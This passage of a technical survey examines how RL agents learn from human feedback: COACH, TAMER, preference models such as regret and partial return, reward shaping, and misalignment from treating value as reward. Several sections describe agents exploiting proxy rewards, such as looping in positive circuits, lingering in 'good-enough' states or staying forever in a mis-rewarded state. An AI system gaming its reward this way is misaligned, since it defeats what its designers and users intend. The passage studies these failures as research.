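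The condition is hard for a trainer to meet, because knowing the learner's exact policy would require the trainer to "peer inside" the learner. In practice, trainers have to estimate the policy by watching the learner's behavior.

### Delayed feedback and long memories

The real-time version of COACH has to handle late and infrequent feedback. It assumes that each signal refers to what the agent did d steps ago, and it keeps an eligibility trace e, a fading record of recent actions. At every step it sets

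e ← λe + ∇π / π, computed for the state and action d steps ago

θ ← θ + α f e

where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that controls how fast the record fades. With λ = 0, feedback affects a single action. With a λ close to 1 it affects a long stretch of behaviour. The agent can keep several traces with different values of λ, and the trainer chooses between them, for instance by pressing a different button.

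The trace brings back some of the adding up that TAMER avoids. Over a whole run, the update for an action depends on

fₜ + λfₜ₊₁ + λ²fₜ₊₂ + …

which is a return with λ in place of γ. If the feedback really is advantage, this does no harm on average, because the later advantages average zero under the agent's own policy. But if the trainer praises every correct step, however skilled the agent has become, a long trace adds up the praise and can make positive circuits profitable again.

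MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH, TAMER and Q-learning on a simulated grid where the direct route to the goal crossed six cells with a penalty. A program gave three kinds of feedback, and they ran each algorithm with each kind 99 times.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH with λ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Learned poorly |
| Fixed judgement of each action | Fell into loops | Learned best | Learned nearly as well |
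| Advantage under the current policy | Struggled, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Started very badly, and 29% of runs never improved | Learned best |

With λ = 0.9, COACH also learned reasonably well from task reward, though more slowly than Q-learning. Each algorithm did best with the kind of feedback it was designed for, so the comparison mainly shows how much worse each one does with a different kind. COACH's performance fell relatively little when the feedback was a fixed judgement, which is useful if the designer is unsure which kind a trainer will give.

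### When a small reward makes a robot forget

The researchers also trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The trainer used a game controller to send −1, +1 or +4. For −1 and +1, λ was 0.95, so an action's credit halved about every 0.45 seconds. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so an action from two minutes earlier still got about 70% of the full credit.

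COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. The first three were following a pink ball, hiding from it, and approaching it when it was far away but backing off when it was near. The other two built on earlier lessons. In one, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and then turn away, and then to do the same with a cylinder. When both were present, the robot went back and forth between them. In the other, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and then sent +4 to reward the whole approach. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

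TAMER learned only the first three, and it tended to forget old lessons while learning new ones. MacGlashan and colleagues set up a case to show why. They taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large signal, and then to move forward when it saw the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. After the trainer gave it a single, smaller reward for this, it moved forward.

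Suppose TAMER predicts feedback of 5 for staying and 4 for moving, and the trainer sends +1 for staying. The prediction error is 1 − 5 = −4, so with a step size of 0.3 the prediction for staying falls to 3.8, and moving becomes the preferred action. Mild praise lowers TAMER's estimate here because it is less than the predicted feedback, whereas in COACH any positive signal makes the action more likely.

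The problem arises when praise becomes weaker, but not necessarily when it becomes rarer. The original TAMER ignores silence, so the prediction would stay at 5 if the trainer stopped pressing the key. In the robot comparison, the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used fading and differential praise, which favoured COACH because they suit its assumptions. The comparison shows that COACH can exploit these strategies, but not that ordinary users would teach this way.

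### Learning from pixels

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks. The extended version, Deep COACH, learned from raw images to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room in the game Minecraft. Training took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than a hundred feedback signals. The original COACH, with a linear policy, often failed to reach the block and sometimes locked into a single action that feedback could not change. Deep COACH avoids this with a term that keeps the action probabilities fairly even, so a few signals can change which action is most likely.

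The trainers gave less feedback as the Deep COACH agent improved, which Arumugam and colleagues take as a sign that feedback depends on the policy. But they also gave less over time to an agent trained with Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER. A trainer who mostly corrects mistakes will give less feedback as mistakes become rarer, even if their judgement of each action never changes. The trainers were two of the researchers, who knew how the algorithms worked.

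Deep COACH also stores stretches of behaviour with their feedback and learns from them repeatedly, which fits poorly with interpreting feedback as advantage. In the three-action example, praise of +5.2 for the middle action would stay in memory after its advantage had fallen to −2.9. The algorithm corrects for changes in how likely the agent is to take an action, but it can't update the trainer's old feedback.

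### An episodic version for three kinds of feedback

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues object that COACH leaves out the discount factor, γ. In their five-state example, going left from the middle state earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it's the better choice only if γ is above 0.6. If COACH ignores γ and counts later rewards in full, it goes left whatever γ is.

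Setting λ equal to γ would fix this example, but a subtler mismatch would remain. COACH weights early and late updates in an episode equally, whereas the gradient of discounted return weights step t by γᵗ. This difference affects only the speed of learning if every state has its own parameters, but it can change the final policy if states share parameters, as in a neural network.

According to the abstract, COACH can behave suboptimally under reward feedback, policy feedback (labelling each action right or wrong) and advantage feedback. But according to the analysis, COACH should converge under advantage feedback, so the objection applies only to reward and policy feedback.

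Their alternative, E-COACH (episodic COACH), starts a new trace in each episode, never lets it fade, and discounts each update by the number of steps so far:

e ← e + ∇π / π

θ ← θ + α γᵗ f e

Rearranging the updates shows that each action gets credit for the discounted sum of all the feedback from then on. If the feedback is reward, that sum is a sample of the action value. If the feedback is advantage, the later terms average to zero and only the action's own advantage remains. In both cases, the average update follows the policy gradient, so Shah and colleagues conclude that E-COACH converges to a local optimum or a saddle point (a flat spot that isn't an optimum).

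For right-or-wrong labels, the proof uses a reward of 1 for each right action and 0 for each wrong one. It is meant to show that the policy that collects the most reward is the one the trainer wants. The proof gives this policy a value of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which assumes that the right actions continue forever. They don't if the task ends at the goal. With these labels in the corridor, stepping away from the goal and back forever collects about 4.7 at γ = 0.9, against 1 for stepping into the goal. Positive circuits are therefore a problem again, and the guarantee for labels holds only if the task continues after the goal.

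E-COACH also works less well with a generous trainer. COACH without a trace can still learn when the trainer adds a constant bonus to every signal, but E-COACH adds the bonuses up, which favours longer episodes. Shah and colleagues report that E-COACH learned from all three kinds of feedback in their simulated grid, but the feedback came from a program that gave consistent signals, not from a generous human trainer.

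### Drifting standards in recent systems

Recent work has not settled on interpreting feedback as advantage. Bahrpeyma's 2026 review accepts that feedback depends on the policy and presents COACH's interpretation of it as advantage. The GUIDE system (2024) instead collects a continuous score from the trainer at every decision and adds it to the task reward. A neural network learns to predict these scores so that it can eventually replace the trainer.

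Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, argue that this network learns from inconsistent data, because trainers may reward an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to head for the goal. They keep the live training phase from *GUIDE* but train the replacement model only on comparisons between short clips from the same window of about five seconds. Suppose a score is g − c, where g is how good the clip is and c is the trainer's current standard. The standard barely changes in five seconds, so it cancels out of the difference between two scores. A window of ten clips gives 45 pairs, and the method treats scores that differ by less than 5% of the range as ties.

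The score is therefore a judgement relative to a standard. This resembles the advantage reading, but the standard changes over time and need not match the agent's policy. The agent then maximises the model's output as a reward, so the system combines an advantage-like reading with a reward reading.

The data came from 50 people who had trained agents on three visual tasks: bowling, finding treasure, and hide and seek. With feedback from the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, the new method beat *GUIDE* on all three tasks. With all 50, it did slightly worse on finding treasure. Another version, which decided each comparison by a vote among the models of all 50 people, gave the best results on all three tasks. It also beat a reward function designed by experts on finding treasure and hide and seek.

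Ji and Chen found clips that looked nearly identical but had very different scores at different times. This is weak evidence for drifting standards, because inattention could also explain it. Stronger evidence is that performance dropped when they allowed comparisons between clips from any time in the session. If the scores were merely noisy, distant comparisons should have been about as reliable as nearby ones. These results suggest that correcting for a trainer's changing standards helps, but none of the experiments included COACH, so they don't show whether its way of correcting would have worked better.

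## When people compare two behaviours, do they count rewards or foresee outcomes?

Ji and Chen collected scores and turned them into comparisons. Many other systems collect comparisons directly. A person watches two short stretches of behaviour, called segments, and chooses the better one. Nobody has to decide what a +1 means, but the designer still has to assume something about how people choose. People may simply add up the rewards they see, so that the choice depends only on what happened in the segments, or they may also consider what is likely to happen next, which makes the choice partly a forecast.

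### From choices to a reward function

The designer gives each segment σ a score f(σ), calculated from a candidate reward function, and assumes that

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(f(σ₂) − f(σ₁)))

This is a preference model, and its S-shaped curve is the logistic function. Two segments with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of four points to 98%. An algorithm adjusts the reward function to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the model, by minimising the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log P over those choices. An agent then learns to maximise the fitted reward.

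Christiano and colleagues made this method popular in 2017 with *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. Their score was the partial return, the sum of rewards inside the segment:

f(σ) = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)

Most later work kept this score. But *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) points out that the reward functions learned in the 2017 study also reflected anticipated rewards. This suggests that people were already considering what would happen after the segment ended.

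### Equal totals, different prospects

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, illustrate the problem with two segments that each have a partial return of −2, although one contains only good moves and the other only bad ones. The same happens in the corridor if we lengthen it to five cells. An agent starts at distance 3 from the goal and receives a reward of −1 for every step. In one segment it takes two steps toward the goal and ends at distance 1, while in the other it takes two steps away and ends at distance 5. Both segments total −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each segment equally often.

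Knox and colleagues propose scoring segments by regret, which is how much expected return the agent's choices gave up compared with acting optimally:

regret(σ) = Σ [V∗(sₜ) − Q∗(sₜ, aₜ)] = −Σ A∗(sₜ, aₜ)

Lower regret is better, so f(σ) = −regret(σ). Each step away from the goal has an optimal advantage of −2, so the bad segment has a regret of 4 and the good one a regret of 0. The model predicts that 98% of choices will favour the good one.

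A related score is the change in expected return, which compares the agent's prospects before and after the segment:

f(σ) = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V∗(s_end) − V∗(s_start)

When the result of each action is certain, the change in expected return is exactly the negative of regret, but the two differ when luck is involved. Suppose an agent can refuse a gamble and get 0, or accept it and get +11 or −10 with equal chances. Accepting is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the right decision. Regret measures the quality of the decision, so it is 0 for accepting, whether the agent wins or loses, and 0.5 for refusing. The change in expected return measures how things turned out, so it is +10.5 after a win and −10.5 after a loss.

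Marklund and Van Roy use the bootstrapped return, which is the rewards so far plus the value of the last state:

f(σ) = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_end)

Here V has no asterisk, because it is whatever the person expects to follow, right or wrong.

The last model comes from Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*. For a segment of L steps, its score is

f(σ) = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(L−2) r_(L−1) + γ^(L−1) Q̂(s_L, a_L)

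where Q̂ is the person's estimate of the last step's action value under the policy they are watching. The estimate can be wrong by up to a fixed amount ν.

The table gives the models' predictions for two comparisons in the long corridor, with γ = 1. The predictions are for people who judge values correctly and, for the last two models, expect the agent to act optimally afterwards.

| Model | Two steps toward or two steps away, both from distance 3 | One step toward from distance 5 or one step away from distance 1 |
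| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial return | −2 and −2, so 50% choose "toward" | −1 and −1, so 50% |
| Regret | 0 and 4, so 98% | 0 and 2, so 88% |
| Change in expected return | 0 and −4, so 98% | 0 and −2, so 88% |
| Bootstrapped return | −3 and −7, so 98% | −5 and −3, so 12% |
| SP3O's model | −3 and −7, so 98% | −5 and −3, so 12% |

The second comparison separates models that account for where a segment started from those that account only for where it leads. The bootstrapped return is higher for a blunder next to the goal than for a correct move far from it. Interpreting single key presses as estimates of expected return has the same problem.

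### Choices in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested partial return and regret against people's choices in a delivery game. A van moves around a grid of 100 cells. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either ends the run. Each move loses 1 point on a plain road and 2 on brick. Coins add a point and roadblocks subtract one. The researchers taught these rewards to online workers as sums of money and let them drive the van. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, mostly three moves long.

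The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 participants for poor scores on a comprehension test and 35 for preferring a collision with a sheep. The remaining 50 made 1,812 choices. On choices not used to fit the models, the average loss was 0.69 for a coin flip, 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.57 for the regret model. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 0.50, 0.54 and 0.57 for a typical choice. The regret model fits better, but it leaves much of people's behaviour unexplained. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models' predictions differ, so the gap could be smaller for ordinary pairs.

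A more direct test compares pairs that have the same difference in partial return. Among these pairs, people tended to choose the segment that had improved the van's prospects more, with a rank correlation of about 0.3 (p < 0.0001). So people consider the future even when asked about a finished segment.

The regret model, which fit the choices better, also produced better behaviour. Knox and colleagues divided the choices into training sets of different sizes, used each model to fit a reward function to each set, and worked out the best policy for that function. With training sets of about 180 choices or more, both models always led to nearly optimal driving, though regret almost always scored slightly higher. With sets of about 18 to 90 choices, regret led to nearly optimal driving more often.

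The researchers collected 375 of the choices in this comparison only to help the partial-return model. From the first 1,437 alone, that model always learned to drive worse than a van moving at random, while the regret model always learned to drive nearly optimally.

### Why partial return can lose the goal

The early failure has a mathematical explanation. Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited choices over every possible pair of segments would be enough to determine which policies are optimal. They prove that the regret model is identifiable. A segment has zero regret if all its actions are optimal and positive regret otherwise, so the top-ranked segments identify the optimal actions in every state. Any reward function that reproduces all the choices must rank the same segments at the top.

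The partial-return model has no such guarantee. Suppose we change the reward in the corridor from −1 per step to +1. Every two-step segment gains 4 points, so the differences between segments stay the same, and so do the predicted choices. But the best policy at +1 per step is to avoid the goal forever, which is the positive circuits problem again. The algorithm therefore can't learn from the choices whether to hurry to the goal or stay away from it.

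The 375 extra choices helped because they included pairs in which one segment ends early. The added 2 points count once in a segment that ends after one step and three times in a three-step segment, which changes the difference between their scores.

Partial return can also fail if people are perfectly consistent. In the gamble above, they would always rank winning over refusing and refusing over losing, even if the prize were 9 instead of 11 and accepting were therefore a mistake. Inconsistent people reveal more, because how often they choose one segment over another shows how large the difference is. Knox and colleagues consider it undesirable for an algorithm to depend on human error having exactly the right form.

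If segments are only one step long, preferences based on partial return also can't reveal the discount factor, which can change the best policy. All these results describe what could be learned if people followed a given model exactly. They show why it would be useful if people judged by regret, but only the experiments are evidence that they do.

### What the regret model asks for

People can judge by regret only if they recognise good decisions when they see them. In Knox and colleagues' delivery game, the best move was hard to find from most cells, so people probably broke this assumption at times. The regret model still did well because bad moves were easy to spot. The assumption is less plausible when the person is a novice in the field, or when designers want an agent that finds better solutions than people can. The model also requires people to ignore luck. A person who sees a lottery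 win may prefer that segment even if buying the ticket was foolish.

Learning from regret is also harder for the algorithm, because regret depends on V∗ and Q∗, which depend on the reward function that the algorithm is still estimating. In principle, it would have to solve the whole task again after every adjustment to that function.

Knox and colleagues avoid this with an approximation called successor features. Suppose a policy crosses eight plain cells and one coin, on average, before it reaches the destination. Its return under any candidate reward function is eight times the reward for a plain cell, plus the rewards for a coin and for arriving. The algorithm computes these counts once for a set of policies. For each new candidate, it uses the counts to calculate every policy's return, and takes roughly the best one as its estimate of V∗.

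This works well if the collection contains a policy that suits the true reward function, which is hard to ensure in a complicated task. Even in the delivery game, which needed only six reward features, learning was slower than with partial return, and the loss was so unstable that the researchers kept the best reward function found during training instead of the last one.

### Separating what people want from what they expect

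The regret model also assumes that people know how the world works. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, a robot looks for treasure on a grid, and one segment takes it to the left edge. Someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left comes back on the right, would see this as progress and could prefer that segment. Suppose the robot knows that the edge is a dead end and assumes that the person knows it too. If it interprets the choice through the regret model, the only remaining explanation is that the person likes the left edge, so it learns a reward for going there.

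With the bootstrapped return, the algorithm fits r and V together, so it can represent the mistake in V. This is possible because V depends only on where a segment ends. If two segments end in the same cell, V cancels out and the choice depends only on the rewards along the way. These comparisons reveal r whatever the person believes, and other comparisons then reveal V.

Marklund and Van Roy prove this under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function expresses the person's preferences over endless futures. The second is that the person compares segments by imagining how each would continue, using one fixed idea of how the agent and the world behave. That idea can be wrong, but the starting point must not affect the imagined future in the long run. Under these assumptions, some pair of functions r and V reproduces the person's choices, and in any pair that does, r expresses the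 person's real goals.

The recovered r can differ from the original by a constant, which is harmless in a continuing task but not in one that ends at a goal.

A test of the method used two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 25-cell grid. One knew the walls were solid. The other thought the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so every corner seemed close to the goal. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward function from both.

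Learning took about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the reward scale, which is a lot for 25 cells. It was slower when the simulated people cared more about the future, because their expectations then outweighed the rewards in each choice. Comparing segments that end in the same state removed most of this slowdown.

The separation works only if people choose by bootstrapped return. This includes people who count only rewards, since V is then 0 everywhere. But if people judge each decision by its advantage and have false beliefs about the world, the errors get into r. Marklund and Van Roy show that in this case none of the three models they compare (partial return, advantage and bootstrapped return) can be relied on to recover the goal.

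No study has tested Marklund and Van Roy's model directly on human data. Knox and colleagues did try a score that ignores the starting state, using true optimal values, but they learned rewards from human choices at least as well with regret. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the starting state, which would make regret in deterministic tasks a special case of their model.

### Forecasting the agent on the screen

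Assmus and colleagues' model requires people to know only how the agent they are watching is likely to continue, whereas the regret model requires them to know the best way to act. The segment itself gives some idea of how the agent will continue. Their model is close to a bootstrapped return plus some error, where V is the value of the agent's current policy.

The prediction then depends on the agent's skill. For a coin-flipping agent in the five-cell corridor, the expected return is −10 at distance 1 from the goal and −30 at distance 5. Moving two steps toward the goal therefore scores 20 points higher than moving two steps away, compared with 4 points higher for an agent that acts optimally afterwards. A less skilled agent loses more from a wrong turn because it takes longer to get back.

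This model also makes it possible to work out how long segments should be. If a person can watch N steps in total, the error in estimating the policy's value is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

(1/(1 − γ)) √(L log(2/δ)/N) + γ^(L−1) ν

The first term grows with the segment length L, because longer segments mean fewer comparisons. The second is the person's forecasting error, which matters less when it applies further in the future. With γ = 0.99, the error keeps 96% of its weight after a 5-step segment and 61% after a 50-step one. In tests with a simulated running robot, the best length increased with the number of steps the evaluator could watch, as the formula predicts.

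The evaluator in these tests was a program that calculated its preferences from the true rewards. Its forecast was the reward the agent went on to collect, and in the robot tasks the program compared each pair 50 times. The results therefore support the mathematics but don't show that people can make such forecasts.

### Changing the person to fit the model

The studies so far look for a formula that fits people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead tried to make people fit a formula. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They used the delivery game and three kinds of intervention, each with a control group:

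- They displayed each segment's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number.
- They trained people to calculate one of the two quantities and choose by it, with practice pairs and corrections.
- They changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

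The table shows how often people chose the segment that the target rule ranks higher, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displaying the number | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
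| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

All the changes for partial return were statistically significant. For regret, the only changes with a significant effect were displaying the number and training in the same game. Each person made up to 50 choices, and the significance tests count individual choices, so they overstate the certainty of effects measured on nine or ten people.

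In every control group, people's choices matched regret more often than partial return. This supports the earlier finding with new participants and helps explain why regret had less room to improve. Fatigue may also have limited its improvement. People who had learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a second game had more difficulty concentrating than those who had learned partial return (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale).

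The effect of rewording the question was less predictable in a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage people to judge by the change in expected return. It had no significant effect on whether they did so, but by one measure it moved their choices significantly closer to those regret would predict.

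When people's choices fit the preference model more closely, the rewards learned from them were usually better. But training people in partial return made the learned rewards worse in the original game. The training sets in that case had too few pairs in which one segment ended early, and adding 50 artificial pairs of this kind improved the results. The partial-return algorithm did better with choices from people trained in regret, possibly because it then learns something close to the optimal advantage function, even though it treats what it learns as reward.

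### Remedy or distortion?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that they change how people express their goals without changing the goals. This is reasonable if the person understands the question and the algorithm interprets the answer accordingly. Someone who says which path had better immediate outcomes is truthfully answering a narrower question. That question may even be more useful, because it leaves the forecasting to an agent that might have a better model of the environment than the person does.

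Participants were less comfortable with the partial return rule, however. When asked how often they agreed that the better path was the one their rule favoured, people trained in regret averaged 6.3 out of 7, and people trained in partial return averaged 4.2. Many in the second group must have chosen paths they didn't consider better. Their answers are useful to an algorithm that assumes partial return, but anyone who later reads them as ordinary preferences will misunderstand them.

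Showing people the numbers carries a more serious risk outside the laboratory. The researchers could calculate them because they had set the true reward function, but in practice the designer is still trying to find out what that function is. If the numbers came from the designer's guess, they would push people toward agreeing with it.

The experiments also can't show whether training changes people's goals, because the researchers assigned the goal and taught it to everyone. To test this, researchers would have to train people on a task where they have their own views about what is good, and check whether those views change.

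Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that designers could also ask both kinds of question and keep the answers separate. With a lottery, people would prefer winning to losing when asked about outcomes, but would call buying a ticket a mistake when asked about decisions.

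## What happens when a judgement of future value is maximised as reward?

Suppose people judge behaviour by where it leads, but a designer treats those judgements as rewards and trains an agent to maximise their sum. Two papers on this mistake seem to reach opposite conclusions. Knox and colleagues prove in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that the mistake does no harm if the algorithm has learned exactly the optimal advantage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that mixing even a little value into the reward can lead to the worst possible policy.

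The two results are compatible because advantage, unlike value, subtracts the value of the state the agent was already in. This subtraction matters a great deal when the numbers are summed.

### Adding up exact advantages

Knox and colleagues start from the general theorem that if the highest reward available in every state is 0, an agent maximises its return by always taking an action with the highest immediate reward.

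The proof is short. No reward is above 0, so no return can be above 0 either. Every state also offers some action with a reward of exactly 0, so an agent that keeps choosing such actions has a return of 0. The best achievable return is therefore 0 from every state, and the Bellman equation becomes

Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × 0 = r(s, a)

The optimal advantage meets this condition because the best action in each state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative advantage. If a designer uses A∗ as the reward function, the policies that maximise the sum of rewards are the ones that were optimal under the original reward. In the corridor, an agent that walks straight to the goal collects a total of 0. An agent that starts at distance 2 and first steps away from the goal collects −2, which equals the change in its original return caused by the detour.

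The discount factor γ has also dropped out of the equation, so any choice of γ leads to the same policy. In Knox and Stone's mazes, however, γ could determine whether the agent reached the goal at all. The theorem did not apply there because the trainers gave positive numbers for correct steps, which made the highest reward in a state greater than 0.

### Potential-based shaping

The rule mentioned earlier gives another way to see why exact advantages are safe. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is called the potential, leaves the best policy unchanged. They also proved that any other addition may lead to a worse policy unless one assumes more about the task.

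Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the sum for an episode of N steps. The potential of each state along the way appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. These terms cancel, which leaves

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because it is the potential of the starting state. It can influence Φ(s_N), the potential of the state where the episode ends, so Grześ requires the designer to set Φ(s_N) to 0. He gives an example with two possible endings, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

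If Φ is V∗, the optimal value function, the shaped reward is r + γV∗(s′) − V∗(s), which averages to Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s), the optimal advantage. So a designer who mistakes the advantage for a reward has in effect shaped the original reward with V∗ as the potential. Ng and colleagues singled out V∗ as a particularly good choice because the agent no longer has to learn anything about the distant future.

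This may help explain why algorithms that assume partial return work as well as they do, even though people's choices fit regret better. Knox and colleagues ran Q-learning on 100 small grid tasks and found that it learned faster from estimated advantages than from the true reward, and faster still from exact advantages. The estimates came from 100,000 simulated, error-free comparisons per task, so the experiment doesn't show whether a few hundred human choices would produce estimates good enough to have the same effect.

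The minus sign in front of Φ(s) is easy to lose in practice, and so is the γ. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, trained a model to estimate from camera images how much of a task a robot has completed, on a scale from 0 to 1. An obvious reward is the plain increase in progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). But with γ below 1, the discounted sum of these increases is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

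The agent therefore gains reward for every moment it spends in a high-progress state, and may stay near the end of the task rather than risk the last step. On three real robot tasks, the average success rate was 85.0% with the γ and a separate reward for finishing, and 41.3% without this form of shaping. Tan and colleagues report that without it, the robot reached "good-enough" states and stayed there.

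Not all designers want the guarantee. *Event2Reward* (2026), another robot system, uses the full formula and sets the potential of final states to 0. *Tev* (2026) deliberately gives up the guarantee for agents on long tasks, so that a failed attempt scores higher the further it got. It keeps the weaker property that any successful attempt outscores any failed one.

### How small errors create loops

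An algorithm that learns from a limited number of choices can only estimate the advantage. Its estimate, Â, for the best action in a state may be 0.3 or −0.2 instead of 0, in which case the theorem no longer applies.

One such error is built into the method. As with partial return, comparisons between segments of equal length can't reveal a constant c added to every estimate. In the corridor, suppose every estimate is 1.5 too high:

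| Step | True optimal advantage | Estimate with c = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From distance 1, into the goal | 0 | 1.5 |
| From distance 1, away | −2 | −0.5 |
| From distance 2, back toward the goal | 0 | 1.5 |

An agent at distance 1 that adds up these estimates can either finish and collect 1.5 or repeatedly step away and back, gaining 1 each time without limit. The error creates a positive circuit like those in the feedback of Knox and Stone's trainers. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate in each state still reaches the goal, because the constant does not change the order of the actions.

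This kind of error does not affect ordinary shaping, because at γ = 1 potential differences add up to 0 around any loop, however badly chosen the potential is. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the set of optimal policies stays the same whether or not the potential is correct. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites unknown true potentials as a reason practical systems relax the guarantee, but a wrong potential only makes the shaping less helpful. The difficulty for human feedback is that shaping needs a true reward to add the potential differences to. Someone who learns Â directly from people's choices has no separate reward, and the errors in Â need not cancel around a loop.

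Knox and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing two agents that used the same Â. One treated it as a reward and maximised the sum, and the other acted greedily, taking the action with the highest Â in each state. Their hypothesis was that the most profitable loop determines which agent does better:

- If some loop has a positive total, the summing agent never ends the task. This is harmful when ending is the right thing to do, and can help when going on forever is right.
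- If every loop has a negative total, the summing agent always ends the task, which is harmful when it should go on.

The experiment used 90 grids of at most five cells by two. In 60 of them the best policy ends the task, and in the other 30 it never does. Varying the number of comparisons (10, 100 or 1,000), the length of the segments and whether the simulated person made errors gave 1,080 runs. The two agents performed differently in only 75 of these, and 73 of the 75 matched the hypothesis. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

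So the loop total predicts the direction of the difference very well. But the hypothesis came from a detailed analysis of 90 small grids, apparently the same ones, so this is a weaker test than one on new tasks would be. The 1,005 runs without a difference also don't show that errors are usually harmless in larger tasks, which have many more loops. Knox and colleagues say that nobody has worked out what determines the loop totals, so a designer can't know in advance which way the agent will lean.

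### Showing what happens after the end

One remedy is to subtract the highest estimate in each state from every estimate in that state, so that the best action scores 0. When Knox and colleagues did this on the 90 grids, the two agents performed identically. But they advise against it, because if people had chosen by partial return, the subtraction could change which policy is optimal. A designer who is sure that people judge by regret also doesn't need to sum the estimates.

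The researchers prefer to include comparisons that continue after the task ends. Once the agent reaches the goal, it stays in a final state where every step has a reward of 0. Suppose one segment enters the goal from distance 1 and then spends a step in the final state, while another takes two correct steps from distance 3. Neither contains a mistake, so a person who judges by regret should choose each half the time. If every step up to the goal has an error of c, the first segment scores c and the second 2c, so the scores match only if c is 0. Segments that ended early had the same effect in the delivery game.

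On 30 random grids, adding such segments moved the highest estimate in each state closer to 0, but not all the way to 0, at every training set size. The main text reports a large improvement for the summing agent and no noticeable change for the greedy one. One figure caption reverses these results, probably by mistake, since the greedy agent never depended on c.

Knox and colleagues conclude that mistakenly treating a judgement of future value as reward is "not ruinous to performance" on average. But they warn against relying on this, because even with the extra segments, the estimates often arbitrarily bias the agent toward ending the task or avoiding its end.

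### Three states and a long wait

Marklund and colleagues consider a different error. They distinguish terminal goals, which a person wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which are useful because they lead to something else. A reward function should express only terminal goals. If it also gives credit for states because they lead to good outcomes, it mixes value into reward.

Their example has three states, which repeat endlessly:

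- In the waiting state the reward is 0. An agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- In the intermediate state the reward is −1. The agent can stay there as long as it likes or move on to the goal.
- At the goal the reward is a large number M, and the agent then returns to the waiting state.

Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on waits 100 steps on average, spends one step in the intermediate state and one at the goal, and starts again. It earns −1 + 20 = 19 in 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible average. An agent that stays in the intermediate state earns −1 per step, which is the worst.

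Suppose now that the learned reward, or proxy, is correct for the waiting state and the goal but gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1. Under this proxy, an agent that moves on earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while an agent that stays earns 1 per step. A perfect optimiser of the proxy will therefore stay in the intermediate state forever and get the worst true score possible.

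The proxy looks quite accurate because it ranks the goal far above the intermediate state, and its error of 2 is small next to a reward of 20. The error does so much damage because the agent can collect the mistaken +1 at every step but can reach the goal only about once in 102 steps. Any proxy reward above about 0.2 for the intermediate state would have the same effect.

### The three theorems

To generalise this, Marklund and colleagues define a degree of conflation, β, which is the share of value in the proxy. Up to a change of scale and the addition of a constant, the proxy is

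(1 − β) r + β V∗

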